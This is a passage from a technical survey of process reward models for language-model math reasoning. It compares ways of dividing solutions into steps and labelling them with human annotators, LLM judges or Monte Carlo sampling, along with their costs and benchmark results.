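The evidence for the extra labels themselves is weaker. When Yang and colleagues trained on the same solutions but cut each one off at its first error, best-of-64 accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell only from 79.2% to 78.0%. It returned to 79.2% when they added enough of these shortened solutions to match the original number of labels. On AIME, the full labels led by one or two problems. The rules fix a real fault in the convention, but much of their measured benefit may come from getting more labels out of each solution. They also rely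 on a language model to split each solution and decide what counts as one unit of reasoning.

### Cutting where the model is uncertain

Liu and colleagues' method, AdaptiveStep, divides an answer at the points where the model was least confident. It records the probability that the model gave to each token it chose, and cuts at the 2% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. It doesn't rely on punctuation, and it works for both mathematics and code. It divided programming answers into an average of 5.69 steps, compared with an average of 14.4 lines, so there are far fewer steps to label than if each line were a step.

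The team also used the resulting PRM to choose between candidate tokens whenever the model was unsure. On 500 MATH problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 25.0% to 28.6% and another's from 38.8% to 42.0%. Math-Shepherd's PRM, used in the same way, reached 27.6% and 41.0%, so the gain over an existing PRM was about one point.

AdaptiveStep ends a step where the model's confidence falls below a threshold, but that threshold is arbitrary, like the formatting rule it replaces. A model can be uncertain whether to write "so" or "hence", which doesn't affect the reasoning, and still write a false equation with complete confidence. The boundaries also depend on the model, so they would shift as training changed the policy. In one test, a PRM trained on steps divided this way did slightly better when it scored at random positions (87.0%) than at uncertain ones (85.8%), which casts doubt on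 the idea that uncertain tokens are the best places to judge.

Liu and colleagues worked with models that write short solutions. *Believe Your Model* (2026), which uses a model's confidence to check its reasoning as it writes, also tried ending steps at uncertain tokens. The steps were far too short until a minimum length was added, and the paper ultimately favored ending steps at blank lines.

### Scoring every token

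Scoring each token removes the need for step boundaries. But a single token, such as "the" or "=", usually can't be true or false, so its score has to mean something else, such as a value model's estimate of the chance of success.

Labelling each token also takes a lot of compute. With eight continuations per token, one R1 chain of average length would need more than 70,000 continuations, compared with 128 for a chain split into 16 sections at eight per section. Liu and colleagues note that this compute requirement has held back PRMs that score tokens. Some developers compromise by scoring at fixed intervals, which makes the step boundaries arbitrary again. Other methods avoid step labels by deriving token rewards from outcome labels.

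### Condensing the chain first

In *OPV* (Outcome-based Process Verifier), Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) use a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to condense the long chain into a short solution before checking it. The summary keeps the steps that lead to the answer and drops failed attempts and repeated checks. The verifier then reads the summary and identifies the first wrong step, if there is one. The first-error convention makes sense again here because the summary is linear and the solutions in the team's benchmark average only about seven steps.

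Condensing the solutions also made human labels more affordable, and experts annotated more than 40,000 solutions. On a benchmark of about 2,200 summarised solutions, OPV, the 32-billion-parameter verifier, scored an F1 of 83.1 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones. Qwen3-Max-Preview, a much larger general model, scored 76.3, and Qwen's 72B PRM scored 70.4. OPV also helped to choose between answers. When a distilled R1 model generated 64 answers per problem and OPV checked each one 64 times, accuracy on the 2025 AIME was 73.3%, 6.7 points higher than with a majority vote.

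Even in these tidy summaries, the exact location of an error is sometimes unclear. Because some errors span several steps, Wu and colleagues accepted an error label if at least two of three experts placed the error within two steps of each other. The verifier's accuracy was 71.9% when it had to identify the exact step and 78.2% when a neighbouring step also counted as correct.

The method depends heavily on the summary. R1-style models write a short summary after the chain of thought, but Wu and colleagues found that these left out crucial steps, so they had DeepSeek-V3 write new ones. When they later used the original summaries to save money, 2 of the 50 flagged solutions that experts checked were correct but poorly summarised. A summariser could also hide a real error by repairing a bad argument or dropping the step that contained the mistake.

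Condensing comes closest to removing the step-boundary problem when the task is to check finished answers. Wu and colleagues used OPV to select answers and find faulty training data, but not to reward a policy. In training, a developer would have to trace each step of the summary back to the tokens that produced it, in a chain of perhaps 9,000, and the failed attempts that the summary omits would have no score. The developer could instead give the whole chain one reward based on OPV's verdict, but then every token would again get the same credit.

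## Who can judge whether a step is correct, and at what cost?

After dividing a solution into steps, a developer still needs a person or a model to judge which steps are correct. DeepSeek doubted both options, arguing that a model's labels might not be good enough and that labelling by hand does not scale. The experience of teams that hired annotators largely supports the objection to hand labelling. The objection to model labels was already doubtful for short solutions to competition problems when DeepSeek published it, but it is more convincing for proofs and for tasks outside mathematics.

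### How OpenAI labelled 800,000 steps

PRM800K is the set of human step labels used in OpenAI's 2023 study, and many later PRMs use it too. Lightman and colleagues worked with the labelling company Scale and showed annotators a GPT-4-based model's solutions to MATH problems. The annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the team did not want to steer them toward one method.

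The paper defines the neutral mark in two ways. In the main text, it is for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix, it is for steps that are correct, reasonable and easy to verify but bring the solution no closer. Rewriting 5x = 6x − 14 as 6x − 14 = 5x would fit the second definition but hardly the first. When the team used the PRM to score solutions, it got the best results by counting neutral steps as correct.

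At first, annotators judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow and repetitive, and it produced only about 5% of the data. For the rest, annotators read complete solutions and stopped at the first wrong step. The team mostly chose solutions with a wrong final answer and a high score from its latest PRM, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. It did this for ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in a similar way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

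Before the main phase, each annotator labelled 30 test questions, and the team admitted only those who agreed with its own labels at least 75% of the time. It also mixed 10 to 20 test problems into each round and removed annotators whose work got worse. The annotators produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The team then dropped about a quarter of the labels, which came from test questions and steps that annotators could not finish, leaving about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training the PRM.

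Lightman and colleagues do not report what their human labels cost, but the labels were too expensive to use for testing their choices about data collection. They used their largest PRM in place of the annotators for those tests.

### Harder problems and other fields

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also from the Qwen team, needed annotators with more expertise, and even they often disagreed. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models: 400 to school problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each to problems from MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators had to find the first wrong step or mark the whole solution as correct. A missing condition or justification counted as an error, as did a wrong calculation.

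The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam. They still hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more, one at a time, until three gave the same answer, and discarded the solution if three never did. The overall discard rate was about 30%.

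Among the flawed solutions that the team kept, the first three experts agreed on the error's location 66.7% of the time for GSM8K and 47.8% for Omni-MATH. Agreement on error-free solutions was much higher, at 95.9% and 80.1%. If the discarded solutions count as disagreements, the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of everything they labelled. Discarding solutions probably also made the benchmark easier, since Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded ones may include especially hard problems.

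Proofs by stronger models take even longer to check. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the questions were open-ended, with no short answer to compare against. Labelling the 1,860 steps took over 500 hours, including three rounds of review. That is about 16 minutes per step, or two and a half hours per solution. At this rate, labelling a dataset the size of PRM800K would take about 215,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work for one person.

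In other fields, it can be harder to say what a correct step is. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps by AI agents that searched the web, used software tools and dealt with customers. An agent may open a sensible link and get an error page, which is neither progress nor a mistake. The team therefore told annotators to mark reasonable steps that achieved little as neutral, and to mark any step that depended on an earlier error as wrong until the agent corrected that error.

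Pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1% of these steps. This rate is not directly comparable with the one for ProcessBench, where experts agreed only if they picked the same step out of a whole solution. The annotators also saw suggested labels from the same three language models, which may have made them agree more often.

A developer may not need new labels for every subject, though. OpenAI's PRM was trained on mathematics labels, but it also chose answers well on recent physics and chemistry exams. Across 234 questions from these and from mathematics exams, it chose the correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. This is encouraging for exam questions with definite answers, but it is weak evidence that a PRM trained this way could judge legal arguments or software design.

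### How a language model labels steps

An LLM can judge steps with only a prompt. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues used to label Qwen's training data gives the LLM a problem and a solution divided into numbered paragraphs. The LLM analyses each paragraph in turn, redoing calculations where necessary. When it finds an error, it explains it, suggests a correction and stops. A program can then mark the earlier paragraphs as right and that paragraph as wrong.

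The team used this method to label 860,000 solutions, far more than it could have had mathematicians label. But its judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, often failed to locate errors. On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, it accepted 90.9% of the error-free solutions but correctly located the first error in only 36.6% of the flawed ones. A PRM trained on such labels can easily learn to miss the same errors.

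Reasoning models can judge more carefully, but they have their own problems. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that changing a few words in the prompt could move a judge's score by three or four points. Some judges tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. A 14-billion-parameter judge usually needed fewer than 3,000 tokens when it was right, but many of its wrong verdicts took 7,000 or 8,000.

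### Scores in early 2025 and since

ProcessBench's F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, so a model cannot score well by approving nearly everything. On the benchmark's MATH problems, Math-Shepherd's PRM accepted 82.0% of sound solutions but located only 18.0% of errors. Its F1 score was 29.5, while the ordinary average would be 50.

These are some of the results that Zhang and colleagues published in January 2025:

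| Model | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | LLM judge | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen's 72B PRM | PRM | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen's 7B PRM | PRM | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | LLM judge | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Math-Shepherd's 7B PRM | PRM | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

Zheng and colleagues reported o1-mini's score in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek published its doubts about automatic labels. A model could therefore already judge steps in short competition solutions fairly well. But o1-mini belonged to OpenAI, and QwQ-32B-Preview, the best open judge in the comparison, was much weaker.

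Progress on specialised PRMs has been slow since then. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a PRM that also reads the steps after the one it is judging, so it can recognise a detour that later proves useful. The 14-billion-parameter version had a reported average of 75.8 in November 2026, below Qwen's 72B PRM from almost two years earlier, though that model is five times the size. The LLM judges in the comparison all date from 2024, so it does not show how well current models would do.

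Two other papers reach somewhat different conclusions about how much labelled data a PRM needs. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) proposes a new training method, but Qwen's older PRM had the best overall ProcessBench score in its comparison. The paper attributes that score to Qwen's large supply of step labels and concludes that such labels remain particularly important for finding errors. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), however, a PRM trained without step labels beat an LLM judge by 8 F1 points on GSM8K and by 14 on OlympiadBench. It learned from a language model's evaluations, so developers may be able to improve on a judge's raw verdicts without hiring annotators.

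Hard2Verify is a better guide to newer models. It uses the same kind of F1 score as ProcessBench, but also tests whether a model can label every step and whether it can tell if a whole solution is correct:

| Model | Labelling every step | Judging the whole solution | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
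| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.3 | 72.8 | 45.4 |
| Qwen's 72B PRM | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

On Pandit and colleagues' test, Qwen's PRM scored less than half as high at finding the first error as it had on ProcessBench. Their standard was stricter, since a step that relied on an unproved claim got no credit. They found that the weaker models marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-5 did much better, but its error rate, averaged over correct and incorrect steps, was still about one in seven. With about nine steps per solution, that is roughly one wrong label per solution.

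Agents' actions were harder for models to label. Fan and colleagues showed annotators suggestions from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which matched the final human labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. Across the team's main test of 20 models, the models judged steps too generously and often confused harmless exploration with mistakes.

DeepSeek's doubt about automatic labels now has little support for short mathematical solutions. It was reasonable for olympiad proofs in 2025, especially for a developer limited to open models, although gpt-oss-120B had considerably narrowed the gap with closed models by October. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models probably judge proofs better. But the policies that developers train have improved too, and their mistakes may be harder to spot. The doubt is best supported for open-ended tasks, where the people labeling steps must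 first agree on what counts as an error.

### PRMs that reason before scoring

An ordinary PRM reads a solution once and outputs only a number for each step. A generative PRM first writes a check of the solution, as an LLM judge does, but its developers have trained it for this task. Its score for a step is usually the probability it assigns to a word such as "yes" or "correct" at the end of the check.

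Khalifa and colleagues built a process reward model (PRM) called ThinkPRM with very little human data. They had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 checks, covering about 8,000 steps, in which every verdict matched the human label. They then trained existing reasoning models on these checks. Training the largest took 4.5 hours on one GPU. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat an ordinary PRM built from the same model and trained on about 712,000 labels.

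The few human labels still mattered. When the team instead selected checks using only the verdict on the final answer, it got nearly twice as many training examples but a clearly worse PRM.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, had their model write a short program to test each step, run it and read the output before giving a verdict. The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM averaged 75.2 on ProcessBench, while a version trained on the same data to answer without reasoning scored 60.0. Most of the gain came from the written reasoning, and a smaller part came from the code. When GenPRM averaged the scores from eight checks, it reached 80.5, and the 32-billion-parameter version reached 82.6.

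The drawback is that each judgement takes a lot of computation. ThinkPRM typically generates 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to check one solution. The olympiad-level solutions in ProcessBench average about eight or nine steps, which works out to a few hundred tokens per step. Eight such checks of a solution would take 8,000 to 40,000 tokens, and GenPRM also has to run its code. This is trivial compared with two and a half hours of an expert's time, but far more computation than an ordinary PRM needs.

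Khalifa and colleagues report two other weaknesses in ThinkPRM. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they give little indication of how doubtful a step is. Once it labels one step as incorrect, it also becomes more likely to label the following steps as incorrect.

### Why a good PRM is hard to recognise

Best-of-N is the cheapest way to test a PRM because it requires no step labels, but it assumes that correct answers come from correct reasoning. Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, the share with at least one wrong step was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

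A PRM can therefore score lower on this test because it detects more errors. Suppose a policy generates eight answers to a hard problem, and the only one with the correct final answer relies on a false claim. A PRM that detects every error gives all eight low scores and has little basis for choosing among them, so it might pick the correct answer one time in eight. A PRM that misses the false claim but detects the errors in the other seven picks the correct answer every time.

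An LLM judge can also score well on a benchmark of step judgements but do poorly at choosing answers. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 on ProcessBench, well above most PRMs of the time. But when Zhang and colleagues used it to mark the steps of eight answers and picked the answer with the highest share of correct steps, average accuracy was 65.3%, below the 66.2% of a majority vote. Accuracy was higher, at 67.6%, when the model compared answers in pairs, so a judge's measured ability to choose answers can depend on how developers turn its judgements into a choice.

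Only Qwen's two new PRMs passed 50% in its averages for finding errors in solutions that reach correct answers, but these averages give a few solutions a lot of weight. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions, and each of its four parts counts equally even though the GSM8K part has only seven of them. Skywork's 7B PRM had the best average among other developers' models, 27.8%, largely because it caught the errors in four of those seven. Over all 521 solutions, it found the error in about 17%. Counting all 521 equally also raises Qwen's 72B PRM from 58.1% to about 66%.

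Developers who keep whichever PRM performs best at best-of-N may end up with one that scores responses mainly by their final answers. Four PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step in over 40% of responses, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to this kind of selection. The training labels may also contribute. A Monte Carlo label for the last step depends almost entirely on whether the final answer is right, and one of the four, Math-Shepherd's PRM, was trained on such labels.

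Testing with human step labels avoids this bias, but the result depends on which solutions are tested and on the cut-off score. A PRM outputs a number, so the tester must decide how low a score must be to count as an error. For Skywork's PRMs, Zheng and colleagues used the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K, and the 7B model's F1 score dropped from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH. The solutions also become outdated quickly. Those in ProcessBench came from 2024 models that wrote short answers, so a developer who wants to know whether a PRM can check a newer policy has to pay experts to label that policy's mistakes.

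## How reliable are step labels estimated by Monte Carlo sampling?

In Monte Carlo estimation, a model continues the solution from a given step several times, and a program labels the step by counting how many continuations reach the known answer. This costs much less than hiring experts to judge each step. The labels are fairly accurate on school-level problems, but on competition problems they disagree with human labels about a third of the time. Developers have since improved the labels, mostly by having another model check them or by leaving out doubtful cases.

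### How Math-Shepherd labels a step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, set out the method in the form that Qwen and others later followed. Several of them worked at DeepSeek, so people at the company knew the method a year before R1, although DeepSeek does not say whether it used such labels in its failed PRM trial. They defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer, and labelled steps like this:

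1. Two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each write 15 solutions to every problem in the GSM8K and MATH training sets.
2. A program cuts a solution off after one of its steps.
3. Another model, called the completer, continues from there to a final answer. It does this eight times.
4. The program compares the eight answers with the known answer and computes the label.
5. It repeats this for every step, and the PRM then learns to predict the labels.

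If N continuations end in the answers a₁ … a_N, and the known answer is a*, the two kinds of label are:

soft label = (number of answers equal to a*) ÷ N

hard label = 1 if at least one answer equals a*, and 0 otherwise

If three of eight continuations reach the known answer, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. To check such labels, they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels agreed with the manual labels 86% of the time when a 70-billion-parameter completer generated four continuations per step. The labels in the dataset are probably less accurate, because they came from a 7-billion-parameter completer. Completers also did much worse on questions they had not seen in training.

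The labels were still good enough to train a process reward model that could improve a policy on short solutions. When that model supplied the reward, a 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model instead raised accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%, respectively. The comparison did not include training with a reward from an answer checker.

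### Eight continuations give a rough estimate

If a step's true success rate is p, a soft label estimated from N continuations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ N). For a step that succeeds half the time, eight continuations give a standard error of 0.18, so a label near 0.3 or 0.7 would not be unusual. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 100 continuations for that step.

The chance of a hard label of 1 is 1 − (1 − p)^N:

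| True success rate | Standard error of the soft label (8 continuations) | Chance of a hard label of 1 (8 continuations) | Chance of a hard label of 1 (100 continuations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 8% | 63% |
| 5% | 0.08 | 34% | 99% |
| 20% | 0.14 | 83% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.18 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A success rate of 5% could come from an incorrect step that the completer occasionally repairs, or from a correct step in a problem that is too hard for it. Either step gets a hard label of 1 about 34% of the time, so the incorrect step is mislabeled about a third of the time and the correct step about two-thirds of the time.

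Sampling more continuations makes soft labels more precise but hard labels more lenient. With 100 continuations, almost any wrong step that the completer can ever recover from gets a hard label of 1. When Wang and colleagues checked their labels, they found that hard labels became less accurate with more than four continuations.

### The label depends on the completer

The same step can get a different label from a different completer. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, studied this by running Monte Carlo estimation on ProcessBench and comparing the results with the experts' labels. They found two kinds of mistake:

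- **Under-estimation:** the completer fails from a correct step because the problem is too hard for it, so the labels put the first error too early.
- **Over-estimation:** the completer repairs a wrong step, so the labels put the first error too late or miss it altogether.

The labels were wrong for 56.2% of solutions with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer and for 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Under-estimation was concentrated in questions the completer rarely solved. With the stronger Qwen model, over-estimation was concentrated in questions it usually solved.

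A better completer therefore only partly helps, because it reaches the right answer more often from wrong steps as well as from correct ones. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen completers with human labels from PRM800K and found agreement of 61% to 67%. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, slightly less than a maths model with 1.5 billion. These figures are far below the 86% reported in *Math-Shepherd*, probably in large part because PRM800K uses competition problems.

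### Likely to succeed is not the same as correct

More sampling gives a better estimate of the completer's chance of reaching the known answer from a step, but it can't establish whether the step is correct. A perfect completer would recover from every mistake and always reach the known answer, so even with unlimited samples, every step would get a label of 1, including the wrong ones.

Xie and colleagues give examples of steps mis-scored by a PRM trained on plain Monte Carlo labels. In a solution that required finding the largest prime factor of 10,101, the PRM gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. It gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion of a base-3 number in another solution.

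A continuation can also reach the known answer through bad reasoning. The program checks only the answer, so it counts the continuation as a success for the step being labelled.

### What the continuations cost

If a solution has n steps of equal length, the average continuation is about half as long as the solution. Sampling eight continuations from every step therefore generates about 4n times as much text as the solution itself, or 40 times for a 10-step solution and 800 times for a 200-step one.

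Monte Carlo labelling is practical for short solutions. But if a developer cut an average R1 chain of about 8,800 tokens into 200 steps, labelling that single chain would take about 7 million tokens.

### Qwen's comparison of label sources

The Qwen team started with about 500,000 questions with known answers. Its models generated six to eight solutions to each question, and a model of matching size then completed each solution eight times from every step. The first PRMs trained this way did not beat a majority vote on average and were poor at finding errors.

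Zhang and colleagues then compared different sources of labels. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set and measured its F1 score on ProcessBench, as well as its accuracy at picking one of eight answers:

| Source of labels | Samples | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
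| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge, the same Qwen data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two middle rows are the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. Monte Carlo labels did better on school problems and much worse on olympiad-level ones. The human labels were also for different solutions, so the last row does not isolate the effect of the labels. Still, they gave the best average with less than a third as many samples, all from MATH problems.

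Under-estimation may explain much of the trouble on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions, compared with 97.1% for the one trained on the judge's labels. Labelling many correct steps in hard problems as wrong would produce such a gap. But Monte Carlo labels do not always make a PRM too strict. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 93.8% of the sound solutions and located only 7.4% of the errors.

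### Thresholds, hard labels and soft labels

A developer could require more than one continuation to succeed before labeling a step correct. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on 3 million samples, and results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose. They recommend labeling a step wrong only if all eight continuations fail.

A lenient threshold makes sense for hard problems but does more harm on easy ones, so no single threshold can suit both. On a hard problem, a correct step with a 30% success rate passes 94% of the time if one successful completion is enough, but only 19% of the time if four are needed. On easy problems, the completer can repair most mistakes, so a lenient threshold lets more wrong steps pass. This fits the falling accuracy on GSM8K in *Math-Shepherd*.

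The evidence on whether hard or soft labels work better is mixed. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference, and at first Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team didn't either. But after the Qwen team filtered out doubtful samples, hard labels did much better on both tests. The team argues that a step is either correct or not, so giving a correct step a soft label of 0.4 only makes the distinction less clear.

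In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the reverse. Their PRM judged 70.1% of steps correctly when trained on soft labels and 63.3% when trained on hard ones. They used a small test set and do not explain how they labelled it. If they also labelled it by Monte Carlo estimation, the test may have favoured soft labels. Soft labels may also be safer when the data hasn't been checked in any other way, since a single lucky continuation changes a soft label by only 1/8 but can turn a hard label from 0 to 1.

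### Keeping only the labels that a judge confirms

Qwen's remedy, consensus filtering, kept only the solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, agreed on the location of the first error. About 40% of the 860,000 samples remained.

A PRM trained on the remaining samples was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. Using only these samples shortens training but not labelling, because Monte Carlo sampling and the judge still have to process every solution.

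The contribution of the Monte Carlo labels is less clear, because the judge's labels alone did about as well in this test. The final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on 1.5 million filtered samples, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the judge scored 61.2, which suggests that the Monte Carlo labels help. The judge and the completer make different kinds of mistakes, so a label they agree on is more likely to be right than a label from either one. But the filter probably also removes many of the harder cases, where a PRM most needs examples.

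Better Monte Carlo labels still help when a judge checks them. Ding and colleagues used QwQ-32B as the judge and trained a PRM on 100,000 samples. The PRM scored 52.5 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels and 60.8 with labels they had cleaned first.

### Searching for the first error

Luo and colleagues, at Google, reduced the cost with a method called OmegaPRM. PRMs usually need labels only up to the first error, so the method uses binary search to find it:

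1. Take a solution with a wrong final answer and cut it in the middle.
2. Sample eight continuations from the cut.
3. If any of them succeeds, assume that the first half is correct and search the second half. If all fail, search the first half.
4. Repeat until the remaining piece is short enough to count as one step.

With 16 steps, this takes four rounds and 32 continuations instead of 128. OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations in a tree and reuses them as new solutions to search. It favours continuations that went wrong after a promising start, because they contain mistakes that the model should have been able to avoid. With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from the ordinary method.

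That figure is the number of labels, not a measure of their accuracy. A binary search is also more vulnerable to a bad estimate. Suppose it tests a correct step from which 20% of continuations reach the right answer. There is a 17% chance that all eight sampled continuations fail, in which case the search moves to the wrong half of the solution and never returns. To reduce such errors, Luo and colleagues had the model attempt each question 32 times and dropped the questions it always or never solved.

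The OmegaPRM paper used the resulting PRM to weight the votes among 64 answers per problem. On 500 MATH problems, this raised the accuracy of a Gemini Pro model to 69.4%. The paper presents this as an improvement from 51%, the model's accuracy with a single answer, but an ordinary majority vote already reached 67.2%. A PRM trained on PRM800K reached 67.6%, and one trained on labels from the slower method gave no improvement over the vote. OmegaPRM's labels were the most useful for picking answers, by about two points, but the experiment provides little evidence of how well they locate errors.

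Later papers disagree about whether tree search is worth using. *MM-PRM* (2025), which covers mathematical problems with images, calls it the most effective way to produce step labels at scale. Ding and colleagues report that plain sampling gave comparable results and ran much more efficiently, because each stage of a tree search has to wait for the one before it.

### Comparing pairs and sampling adaptively

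Another approach is to train the PRM to predict which of two possible next steps is better, instead of predicting each step's success rate. rStar-Math, a 2025 method for training small models, does this. Both steps follow the same partial solution, so a hard problem lowers both success rates and affects the comparison less than it affects either rate.

Luo and colleagues trained a PRM to compare pairs of steps. If two steps have success rates p and q, the training target for preferring the first is (1 + p − q) ÷ 2, so rates of 6/8 and 2/8 give a target of 0.75. This PRM judged 64.2% of steps correctly, about the same as one trained on hard labels and well below the 70.1% for one trained on soft labels.

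Comparing steps in pairs doesn't remove the sampling error. If continuations from both steps reach the correct answer half the time, the difference between estimates from eight continuations each has a standard error of 0.25, so chance alone can easily make one step look better. A wrong step that is easy to repair can also still score higher than a correct step that is hard to continue.

Adaptive sampling addresses sampling error by generating more continuations for steps whose estimates are uncertain. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) start with six continuations per step and allow up to 32. Steps with a success rate between 0.4 and 0.6 got 20 on average, while those below 0.2 or above 0.8 got about seven. Their baseline uses 16 for every step.

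Adaptive sampling improves precision only slightly. At a success rate of 0.5, going from 16 to 20 continuations reduces the standard error from 0.125 to 0.112. The main benefit is that clear cases need fewer continuations. The method also suits soft labels better than hard ones, because the difficult cases for a hard label have success rates near zero, where adaptive sampling uses the fewest continuations.

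In best-of-N tests with four policies, the PRM trained by Ma and colleagues scored on average 0.8 to 3.3 points higher than one trained on PRM800K. However, they list the same 500 MATH problems as both a source of training data and a test, which may have inflated the averages. They did not compare their labels with human labels.

### Training on noisy labels

SCAN, the method that Ding and colleagues developed, tries to clean Monte Carlo labels without a stronger judge. It first has a model answer each question 64 or 128 times. The share of correct answers, which the paper calls self-confidence, shows how well the question suits the model. SCAN then makes four changes to the usual method:

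- It concentrates on questions that the model usually solves, where the labels are more reliable.
- It treats solutions with correct answers as entirely correct and runs Monte Carlo estimation only on the others.
- It uses soft labels for the two steps before the apparent first error, because the real error often comes slightly earlier.
- It divides those soft labels by the self-confidence, up to a maximum of 1. A step with a success rate of 0.375 on a question that the model solves half the time gets 0.75.

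On ProcessBench, this reduced the share of wrongly labelled solutions from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama as the completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen. At least part of the reduction comes from leaving out hard questions rather than labelling them more accurately. Producing 197,000 training samples took 374.5 GPU-hours.

The main remaining weakness is the assumption that a solution with a correct answer has only correct steps. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that SCAN cannot catch errors in these solutions. This is a serious gap on olympiad-level problems, where ProcessBench's experts found errors in about half of the solutions with correct answers.

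To reduce over-estimation, Xie and colleagues used an LLM judge to check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being labelled. They counted any that did as failures. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer and a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with human labels rose from 66.5% to 69.3%. Checking for an explicit correction is easier than finding errors from scratch, but it misses continuations that repair a mistake without mentioning it.

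The team then trained a PRM on these labels and replaced each label with the PRM's score wherever the two differed by more than a set threshold. They retrained the PRM and repeated this with smaller and smaller thresholds. The procedure brought a large improvement, although it assumes that a large disagreement usually means the label is wrong. That is a bold assumption when about 30% of the labels still differ from human ones, and a mistake the PRM makes consistently could survive every round.

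The table compares ProcessBench results for PRMs that all started from 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models:

| Team | Labels | Samples | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Monte Carlo only | 128,000 | 30.4 |
| Xie and colleagues | Repaired steps no longer counted as successes | 128,000 | 44.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | The same, then revised by the PRM | 128,000 | 57.4 |
| Ding and colleagues | SCAN with a 1.5B completer | 101,000 | 56.8 |
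| Ding and colleagues | SCAN with three completers | 197,000 | 59.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Monte Carlo filtered by a 72B judge | 1,500,000 | 73.5 |

Cleaned Monte Carlo labels can therefore match PRM800K's average on this benchmark at a fraction of the cost, but the results differ on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, the better SCAN model located 44.2% of errors, against 35.7% for the PRM trained on human labels, but accepted only 47.8% of the sound solutions, against 87.3%. Used as a reward, the SCAN model would often penalise correct reasoning. Qwen's filtered labels still give much better results, but they needed a much larger judge and several times as much data, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

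### Long chains and known answers

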